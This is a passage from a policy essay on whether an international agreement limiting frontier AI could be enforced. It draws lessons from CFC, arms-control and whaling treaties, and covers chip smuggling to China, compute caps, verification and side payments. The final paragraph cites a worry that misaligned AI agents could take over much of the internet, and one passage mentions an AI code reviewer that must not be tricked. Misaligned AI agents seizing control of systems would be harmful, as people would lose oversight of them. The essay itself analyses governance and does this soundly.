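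Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol as shallow too, citing a study's conclusion that the protocol codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make. That is a fair description of the 1987 target but a poor one of the complete ban that followed. Their argument also doesn't quite account for how the protocol deepened. It had trade penalties from the start, and the main thing governments added in 1990, along with the ban, was money for poorer countries. That difference may be smaller than it looks, because donors can punish a country by withholding the money.

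The landmine ban fits this argument better. Dozens of countries destroyed their mines without inspectors to enforce the ban, but this doesn't prove that a treaty can work on goodwill, because many of their armies had little use for the mines. Some of these countries withdrew from the treaty when they wanted mines again.

### Are most violations deliberate?

The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) take the opposing view in *On compliance*. They argue that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. "States usually keep their promises" and "states cheat whenever it suits them" are therefore competing starting assumptions rather than findings.

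Chayes and Chayes argue that most violations happen because a treaty is unclear, because a government lacks the means to carry it out, or because of social and economic changes the government couldn't control. They therefore consider punishment the wrong response and think governments should talk the problem through and offer technical help or money. They also value openness, since a state that expects discovery has less to gain from cheating, whether or not anybody punishes it.

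Downs and colleagues respond with the example of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty never defined "naval base" or "fortification", so some of what Japan built on its Pacific islands could be put down to misunderstanding. But neither misunderstanding nor an inability to build a smaller ship explains why Japan built a cruiser 20 percent over its announced size.

The weapons and whaling cases mostly support Downs and colleagues, because the Soviet Union, Iraq, North Korea and Syria knew what they had promised and hid what they were doing. Incapacity and gaps in the rules explain more in the commercial cases. Malaysia had weak export controls, and some factories didn't have to report their CFC production.

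Both accounts are often right about the same violation because they concern different people. The Chinese foam makers knew that CFC-11 was illegal and used it because it was cheap. Their government may simply have failed to find the factories. Better laboratories and monitoring would help such a government, but they would not have stopped the Soviet leadership, because it already knew about the violations.

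These cases can't show whether deliberate violations are more common than inadvertent ones, because historians are more likely to write about secret weapons programmes than late paperwork. Chayes and Chayes could be right that most violations are inadvertent even if the most dangerous ones are deliberate.

### Reviews of many treaties

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader test in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 11 databases and found 224 statistical studies of treaties' effects among 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. One of the researchers told Nautilus that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

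The studies measured very different things, so the team converted the results to Z-statistics to compare them. A Z-statistic is usually an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. It therefore combines the size of an effect with the precision of the estimate. For example, an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 and an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 both give a Z-statistic of 2.

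Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Among the other treaties, on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

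The model predicts the review's poor result for transparency when a violator has nothing to lose. "Transparency" also covers practices as different as a government's report on its own human rights record and a foreign observer on a whaling ship. The review is therefore decent evidence that reporting alone achieves little, but weak evidence about inspectors.

It also has its own selection problem. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child appeared to have the most harmful effects, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for the diplomatic credit, knowing they would face few consequences. Similarly, enforcement will look more effective than it is if governments accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and less effective than it is if they save penalties for the treaties that are hardest to keep.

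Timing raises the same difficulty. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from the date a treaty was signed, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from the date it took legal force. The researchers think negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments. Governments may also sign after they have started to change, much as DuPont endorsed limits on CFCs a year before the Montreal Protocol.

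CNAS lists 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster munitions. The list records each rule's type, legal force and motive, and whether it succeeded. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from this history that a weapon's military value matters most to whether control succeeds. States weigh that value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising the weapon seems. Control is also easier if the rule is simple, few countries have to agree, and each can see whether the others comply, with or without formal inspections.

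The list has no column for military value or verification, so conclusions about them rest on the researchers' reading of each case. Two other conclusions are easier to check. Complete bans seem to work better than partial ones, since of the three attempts that only regulated how armies used a weapon, two failed and one had mixed results. Legal force seems to matter little, because all six arrangements that never aimed at a binding treaty had at least some success. But this second comparison is biased against treaties, because when unwritten restraint breaks down, there is often no agreement to list.

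The list also gives the biological and chemical weapons bans the same grade, "generally successful, with some exceptions". One exception was a Soviet programme with perhaps 70,000 staff. The grade makes sense if success means armies rarely use the weapon, but giving both bans the same grade hides any difference inspectors may have made to secret production.

Lamberth and Scharre put more weight on reciprocity, the fear that an enemy will respond in kind. They cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Reciprocity is a form of L that needs no treaty body to impose it, but it depends on the enemy noticing the violation, so a hidden stockpile would not provoke a response.

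Retaliation can also punish mistakes. Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War. In August 1940, German aircraft went off course and bombed central London by accident. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler answered with the Blitz.

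## What would be gained by breaking a limit on frontier AI, and by whom?

Several of the past bans lost members when the banned activity became more valuable, and frontier AI is already extremely valuable to the companies that make it. A limit might cap the compute used to train a model or require a wait between generations of models. Under most such limits, companies could keep selling the models they already have. The private gain from breaking the limit, B − A in the formula, is therefore the difference between what a company would earn with stronger models and what it would earn without them, which is less than its whole AI revenue.

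### Developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances to investors in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $693 million.

OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use Claude, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as a cost, but OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales through partners. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion.

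Investors expect much more. In November Anthropic sold shares at a price that valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026), and the price rose 17 percent on the first day of trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

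These valuations allow a crude estimate of what a limit would cost shareholders. Anthropic's first-half revenue was $32.6 billion when annualized, so the offer price was about 46 times yearly revenue. Ten times revenue would be a generous price for a company that had stopped growing. At that price Anthropic would be worth $326 billion, so almost four-fifths of its valuation depended on growth. This overstates the effect of a limit, because revenue was still rising quickly after June and Anthropic could also grow by selling its existing models to more customers.

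Anthropic has also promised to spend money it doesn't yet have. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its commitments at about $800 billion, which is nearly 25 years of revenue at its first-half rate. At least $269 billion of this is owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). If a limit stopped Anthropic's growth, it would still owe the money. It could use the compute to run existing models, but only if enough customers wanted them.

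DuPont could give up CFCs easily because they brought in about 2 percent of its revenue. A limit on frontier AI would be harder to bear for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have almost no other business, than for Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising.

The gain from breaking a limit depends largely on whether the limit binds everyone. A developer that stopped alone would lose customers to competitors with better models. If all developers stopped, none would lose customers this way, and each would save the cost of training its next model, so some might become more profitable. But a company that then cheated would be the only one selling a better model, so the gain from cheating is largest when everyone else complies.

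### Chip makers and data-centre owners

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has been making far more money than the developers. It reported a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to late October 2026. Data centres accounted for about 93 percent of the revenue.

Nvidia doesn't report how many of its chips train new models and how many run existing ones, so nobody outside the company can say how much of its data-centre sales a limit on training would remove. A limit that removed a fifth of those sales would cost Nvidia about $21.5 billion a quarter. By comparison, the American chemical industry lobbied the Senate for the Chemical Weapons Convention with well under $1 billion of yearly trade at stake.

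Nvidia's own commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the most mixed incentives. They rent compute to Anthropic, and nearly half of its revenue passes through their online marketplaces, but they also sell competing AI services. A limit that slowed Anthropic might help those services while leaving the three companies with unused data centre capacity.

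### Governments

A government can expect economic gains from frontier AI, such as tax revenue and more productive firms. These don't have to come at another country's expense. Military gains, however, depend on being ahead of a rival.

The argument that even a small lead could be decisive rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes this idea as central to the American debate about technology controls on China. In an interview with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Anton Leicht says that AI developers increasingly find that their models help them build better ones "faster and faster" (Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

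An example with invented numbers shows why this would matter. Suppose a country's AI research ability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path six months behind.

| Months since the leader began | Leader's ability | Rival's ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 21 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 3 |
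| 23 | 24.0 | 3.4 | 7 |

The rival is never more than six months behind, but by month 23 the leader is seven times as capable. If capability doubled every 12 months instead, the leader would stay about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technical advantage over Iraq in 1991.

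Sceptics doubt both the acceleration and what it would achieve. Research may get harder as fast as AI improves at it, or be held up by experiments and new chips that can't be rushed. The rival may also copy or steal the leader's methods instead of developing its own. A better model also has to be put to use before it strengthens an army. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy because organisations change slowly. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union, though it had few bombs for much of that time.

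The sceptics' argument from slow adoption seems strongest for economic gains. It is weaker for tasks such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, where a government could use a new model almost at once. But whether governments comply depends more on what they believe they would gain than on what they would actually gain. Soviet generals, for example, built a huge germ weapons programme on a plan that their own bombers couldn't carry out against most of the United States.

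China's government doesn't accept that AI development should slow. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, its foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". Scott Singer, a Carnegie researcher, attributes this partly to fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy. He thinks China's position may change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

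### Chip smuggling into China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. China never agreed to these controls, so its government breaks no promise when a Chinese company buys a restricted chip. Chip smuggling is therefore weak evidence about whether states would keep an AI agreement, but it shows how buyers and middlemen react when a ban makes compute scarce.

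Trade statistics show signs of the smuggling. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers had to deceive Malaysian officials but had no reason to deceive Chinese ones, which would produce this kind of gap. Customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when a shipment changes destination on the way.

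Other estimates are much larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment uses 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $30 billion, nearly ten times the gap in the Malaysian figures. Either most of the chips took other routes or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

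Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries over the internet, which the export controls didn't originally cover. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that this gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip) in 2026, and that the figure may reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) thinks that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

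Prices show how much the smugglers could earn. In June 2023 Reuters found dealers in Shenzhen selling Nvidia's A100 chip for about $20,000, twice the usual price. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that servers with the newer B200 cost about 50 percent more in China than in the United States. At a 50 percent markup, a smuggler could lose one shipment in three and still break even, ignoring transport, bribes and the risk of prison. The premium may have been lower in 2025 because smuggling had become easier or because renting had reduced demand, but two reports about different chips aren't enough to establish either explanation.

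The law allows severe penalties, including up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation of American export controls. By November 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, over chips worth billions of dollars (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026)). Singapore has prosecuted middlemen for lying to suppliers to buy servers. It charged four companies in July and seized assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars (Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026)). In November it brought 41 charges against a company director in a case involving 917 servers (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026)).

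Enforcement has been slow. The American government began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, in 2024, and the criminal investigation was still open two years later. Megaspeed says it takes its export obligations "extremely seriously" and has cooperated. Grunewald reports that the company had bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers, and recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. Nvidia gets paid wherever a chip ends up, so it has little commercial reason to look hard for smuggling. But it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after American investigators asked for its sales records.

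The controls still had some effect. Chinese companies paid more for smuggled chips, and without the controls they would probably have bought many more. Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for its next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre chips to China. But the American government may not keep the controls as they are. Rhodium Group expects a policy somewhere between bargaining with China over them and enforcing them strictly.

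### Restraint without a treaty

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures to handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited that decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web.

A developer that paused alone would be like the American company that sold a safer match before the law required it, but would risk far more than a 5 percent difference in cost. The pause might also do little good. Leicht points out that if even one major developer keeps going, "we still face almost as much risk".

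But restraint can have commercial value. Anthropic warned investors that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they thought the company was failing at it. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so a reputation for caution may be worth some lost sales.

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment. The company kept selling its existing models and continued smaller-scale research, so the delay cost it much less than a real halt would have.

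The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. A small effect is plausible when one company postpones one step while its competitors carry on. But the estimate comes from a model, and it doesn't measure whether Anthropic used the time to make its next system safer. It is also weak evidence about the effect of a delay that bound every developer, which could be much larger.

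Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause could cost it more than the training delay. It estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its rules. That share of first-half revenue alone is $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, some of which Anthropic would presumably have lost with better filters.

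Developers could try to agree on a slowdown among themselves. Leicht says they would first have to decide what counts as a slowdown, and some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop them from coordinating. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking for the tools to pace development deliberately. Signing requires little sacrifice, but a real slowdown could reduce the value of the shares that many of them probably own.

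### Do the leading firms want limits to protect themselves?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals for binding rules "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that companies were trying to shape regulation to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since DuPont and the Diamond Match Company both stood to profit from bans they came to support. Big companies can also spread the cost of tests and paperwork over more sales than small ones.

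Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that it had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small firms, but a weaker one to the claim that it wants to slow rivals of its own size, which the law did cover.

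Whether a limit would protect the leading companies depends on its design. Expensive licences would keep newcomers out. A ceiling on capability might erode the leaders' advantage, because they would have to stop while everyone else caught up, and customers could then choose among equally good models on price. A company that wanted to protect a lead would therefore have good reason to support licences but oppose a ceiling. Amodei's opposition to a general pause is consistent with that motive, but also with a sincere belief that a pause would be harmful or unworkable.

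The proposals would also hurt the leading companies. Anthropic's valuation depends on rapid growth, and rules that delay its next model could slow that growth. Amodei may accept this risk because he fears the technology, because he expects rivals to lose more, or both.

The American match reformers faced the same mixture of motives in Diamond. They didn't have to establish whether the company was sincere, because it gave up its patent on the safer match before Congress passed the tax.

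## How could a frontier AI agreement make compliance pay?

A developer that supports a limit for selfish reasons may still comply if compliance is profitable. Whether it is profitable depends on what the limit forbids, and the main proposals differ widely on that.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Developers would need approval and monitoring to use between 10²² and 10²⁴, but could do smaller training runs freely. The cap is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The treaty would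 also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, but companies could keep running their existing models.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development but opposes stopping it. In September 2026, he proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the same access as an employee, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers that includes a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. Parekh reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

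The proposals also differ in whether the United States would keep its lead. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives it up, because China could catch up to the cap. Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown could preserve the lead, which Finke (2026) puts at about seven months in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. An agreement will probably not suit both the American and Chinese governments on this point.

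### Talks between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit AI training. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). But Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi had both rebuffed calls to slow AI development.

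Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would be hard to verify, and it may require little that either army wasn't already doing.

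Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent also said that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes this expects a large strategic gain from better AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

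### Could lawful AI replace the lost profit?

Both proposals let developers sell their existing models, so A, the payoff from the lawful alternative, starts well above zero. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest moving compute from research to customers. In their example, a company that would otherwise use 66 percent of its compute to make models more capable uses 20 percent for that and 51 percent to serve customers. Developers have promised to buy huge amounts of compute, so they would welcome another use for it. But the company would need enough extra demand for its existing models to fill that capacity, and it might have to cut prices to get it.

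Narrow AI, built for one task, is a weaker substitute for general AI than it first appears. Scher and colleagues would exempt safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but companies can already sell those. A ban on stronger general models raises the profit from narrow ones only if customers switch to them. Businesses may not need to switch, because they can keep using the general models they already have, whereas refrigerator makers had to buy another gas when CFCs disappeared.

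Safety work can make compliance profitable only if someone pays for it. Governments could create demand by requiring more testing, much as the Montreal Protocol created a market for CFC substitutes, but auditors would earn most of the income and developers would bear the cost. If a government paid developers to do the work, the money would be a side payment. Companies would also be tempted to describe ordinary research as safety research, as smugglers once labelled new CFCs as recycled.

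These substitutes could cover much of the loss from a two- or three-month wait, because the developer would still get to sell the next model. They are much less likely to cover the loss from a decades-long cap. They also do not replace a government's strategic gain, since a lawful model that both rivals can build gives neither a lead.

### How a larger gain raises the detection chance needed

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of what AI is worth. The lawful alternative (A = 70), the penalty (L = 50) and the payment (S = 50) are the same as in the first example with a side payment. Only B, the value of the banned activity, changes.

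As before, the chance of detection must exceed (B − A)/(L + S) if a violator keeps the gain even when caught, or (B − A)/(B + L + S) if inspectors stop the project in time.

| Value of banned activity (B) | Temptation (B − A) | Detection chance needed, violator keeps the gain | Detection chance needed, inspectors stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 120 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
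| 150 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 130 | Impossible | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 930 | Impossible | 0.85 |

If inspectors arrive too late, even certain detection fails to deter cheating once the gain, B, reaches 170, and the parties would need a larger penalty or payment. If inspectors arrive in time, a high enough chance of detection always deters, although the chance needed is close to certainty when the gain is enormous. For an AI agreement, finding a forbidden training run in its first month could therefore be far more useful than proving a year later that it happened.

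### Checking chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory and searching for existing ones through company reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

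A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which training becomes illegal, and about a week to reach 10²². A small group with unmonitored chips could therefore run modest training projects but, at current efficiency, nothing near the frontier. Someone who hid 1,600 chips could reach 10²⁴ in a week, and smugglers have already hidden far more chips than that from the American government.

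Inside a monitored data centre, inspectors would have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to do this, but those still need development, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. Methods for checking chips remotely are also at an early stage. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, find that some verification methods are more developed than others and that any arrangement acceptable to both countries needs more research and testing.

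Company records could help. Dean and Larsen want each developer to log how it uses every hour of chip time. They argue that a company determined to cheat could get around the logs alone, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a developer limited to 20 percent for capabilities research could secretly use 26 percent, nearly a third more than it declared. That margin may be tolerable in an agreement to slow development, where cheating gains a company some speed, but it is harder to accept in a ban on a single dangerous training run, because the whole run might fit within it.

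Developers have begun to offer some access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. The company has also started working with embedded evaluators. But Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that evaluators inside American companies don't tell Beijing whether another American laboratory is working in secret. Each government would want inspectors it trusted in the other's country.

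That could create the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections good enough to catch cheating also reveal secrets. Data centres hold commercial software and may do military work. One partial solution is for an AI system to review a company's code and report only possible violations to human inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes this among 28 ways of checking limits on research, but warns that inspectors would have to make sure the system received all the code and that nobody could trick it.

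### Why a fixed cap on compute weakens

Better methods let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, so a developer could then train it without breaking the cap. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, this would take two years. Amodei says AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer of 2026, so compute needs may fall faster than the historical rate.

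Recent frontier models may also have used less compute than outsiders thought. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One commenter replied that "most" meant Anthropic's strongest models could have used more. Even so, a cap based on guesses about a competitor's compute could be far off.

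This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips, although research is much harder to check. Scher's 2026 paper cites a finding that researchers had used less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations in two leading models. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable", and the draft treaty would let anyone own twice as much capacity without monitoring. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret researcher would eventually need more chips to find out which ideas were useful.

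Inspectors could also monitor the people who do the research. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and suggests interviews, rewards for whistleblowers and auditors at the main companies. He guesses that a criminal ban would cut research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would stretch the four years to about 42. The guess is very uncertain, and it may not hold if AI systems take over the research, because people can easily copy those systems and run small ones on ordinary computers.

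A limit could instead use a measure closer to capability. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient training method lowers the loss, so it would bring a developer to the limit sooner instead of helping the developer evade it. But pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stop pretraining at the agreed loss and keep improving the model through reinforcement learning. Inspectors would also have to test the model itself, which a hidden project would never allow.

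### Paying with models, chips or money

Scher and colleagues suggest that security and access to AI infrastructure could attract reluctant countries, but they don't work out the terms. The earlier cases suggest that the provider should be able to withdraw the benefit if the recipient cheats, and that the benefit should not help with the banned activity. The second requirement is hard to meet when the benefit is access to models or chips.

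A company that offers a model over the internet can cut off access at once, much as donors could stop sending North Korea fuel oil. Giving a country its own copy would be more like Britain's early payment to Spain, because nobody could take the copy back. Either kind of access could speed up a rival's AI development if the model is good at AI research. Scher's list of ways to enforce a research ban includes preventing the spread of such models, so the parties could not safely share their best models.

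Chips have the same weakness as the reactors in Atoms for Peace, since the hardware that runs a lawful model can also train an illegal one. Renting out chips in a monitored data centre would be safer than shipping them, because inspectors could watch their use and the owner could switch them off.

China may not value an offer of chips highly. The most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy with a licence is the H200, and AsiaOne reports that Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few of them while China develops its own. Chips would be useful as a side payment because Washington can stop the supply, but that also gives Beijing good reason not to depend on them.

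Money helps a rival less directly, and a fund could pay it in instalments. Two percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's yearly revenue, at their 2026 rates, would be about $1.7 billion, roughly seven times the average yearly budget governments agreed for the Montreal Protocol's fund for 2027–2029. That might be enough to persuade countries to comply if they have no frontier developers and mainly want access to medicine, education and computing. It would hardly affect China's decision, because China expects military and economic gains that a fund of this size could not match.

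Equality under a common cap may be the most valuable thing the United States could offer China. China would no longer face a rival with better models, and neither country would have to give the other money or chips. But the American government would have to give up a lead that it considers its best defence.

### Threatening to restrict trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it "permanently in second place". They want the United States to be ready to threaten sharp cuts in trade so that China agrees to a mutual slowdown. In the model, the threat raises T, the loss a country suffers by staying out. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both used trade penalties this way, and the penalties seem to have helped persuade countries to join.

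The Montreal Protocol is a limited precedent for trade throttling. Its parties restricted trade in CFCs and related products with all non-parties, whereas broad restrictions on China would hurt many American firms outside AI. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earth metals during a tariff dispute. Bessent says that the United States does not want to decouple from China, and the two governments are negotiating tariff cuts, so China might reasonably doubt that the United States would carry out a threat of broad restrictions.

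The United States already restricts the exports most relevant to AI. A restriction that applies whatever China does gives China no reason to sign an agreement. Washington would have to offer to relax the chip controls to make them an incentive, but more chips would make cheating easier. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". That keeps chips scarce in China but leaves American negotiators with less to offer.

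Nicholas Miller's work on nuclear sanctions suggests another difficulty, since the threat of sanctions worked best on states that depended heavily on the United States. Many smaller countries still do, so trade penalties may work better for bringing them into an existing agreement between the United States and China than for getting China to agree in the first place. China's leaders may also see a threat as proof that the talk of safety is an excuse to contain their economy.

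An agreement between equals would also need a penalty for American violations, and trade throttling doesn't provide one. Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. That would make punishment easy and immediate. It would also let a party shut down lawful services during an unrelated quarrel, and Finke doesn't assume that governments would accept this arrangement.

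### Time limits and notice

A permanent cap would be hard to sign, because nobody knows how useful or dangerous AI will be in ten years. Finke recommends a fixed first period during which a new international organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. Those conditions should depend on whether development has become safe. Finke also considers a vote on renewal when the period expires, but developers that expected the limit to lapse could spend its last months preparing for a burst of training.

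Parties could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips to catch up and is building a data centre for them. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built is about four months, so a party that gave notice when building began would be free to train again by the time the data centre was ready. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 percent had shorter notice periods.

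A four-month notice period suits a party worried about outsiders, but it gives the others little time to respond to a withdrawal. A country that complied would still have data centres full of chips running lawful models. It could plan a new training run during the notice period and start as soon as it ended, much as Japan did with commercial whaling.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that removes the chips and the factories that make them. They think rebuilding might then take a decade or more. But removing the chips would also end the lawful AI business, which lowers A and increases the temptation to break the agreement. Negotiators can't easily have both a profitable substitute and a slow return to the banned activity, because the chips needed for the substitute also make the return fast.

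### Where the historical comparison fails

CFCs and landmines had fairly narrow uses, such as cooling refrigerators and guarding borders, but a general-purpose AI model can write software, design drugs and plan a military operation. No single substitute can therefore replace it, and negotiators would struggle to write exemptions for harmless uses. Biological research is the closest earlier case, and governments never managed to agree on inspections for it.

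The earlier treaties also had more time. Governments needed three years to turn the Montreal Protocol's 50 percent cut into a ban. CFC-11 emissions started rising after 2012, but scientists didn't report the rise until 2018. In September 2026 Amodei worried that a misaligned group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Even if his timeline is much too short, an agreement whose members need three years to change a threshold would fall behind the technology.

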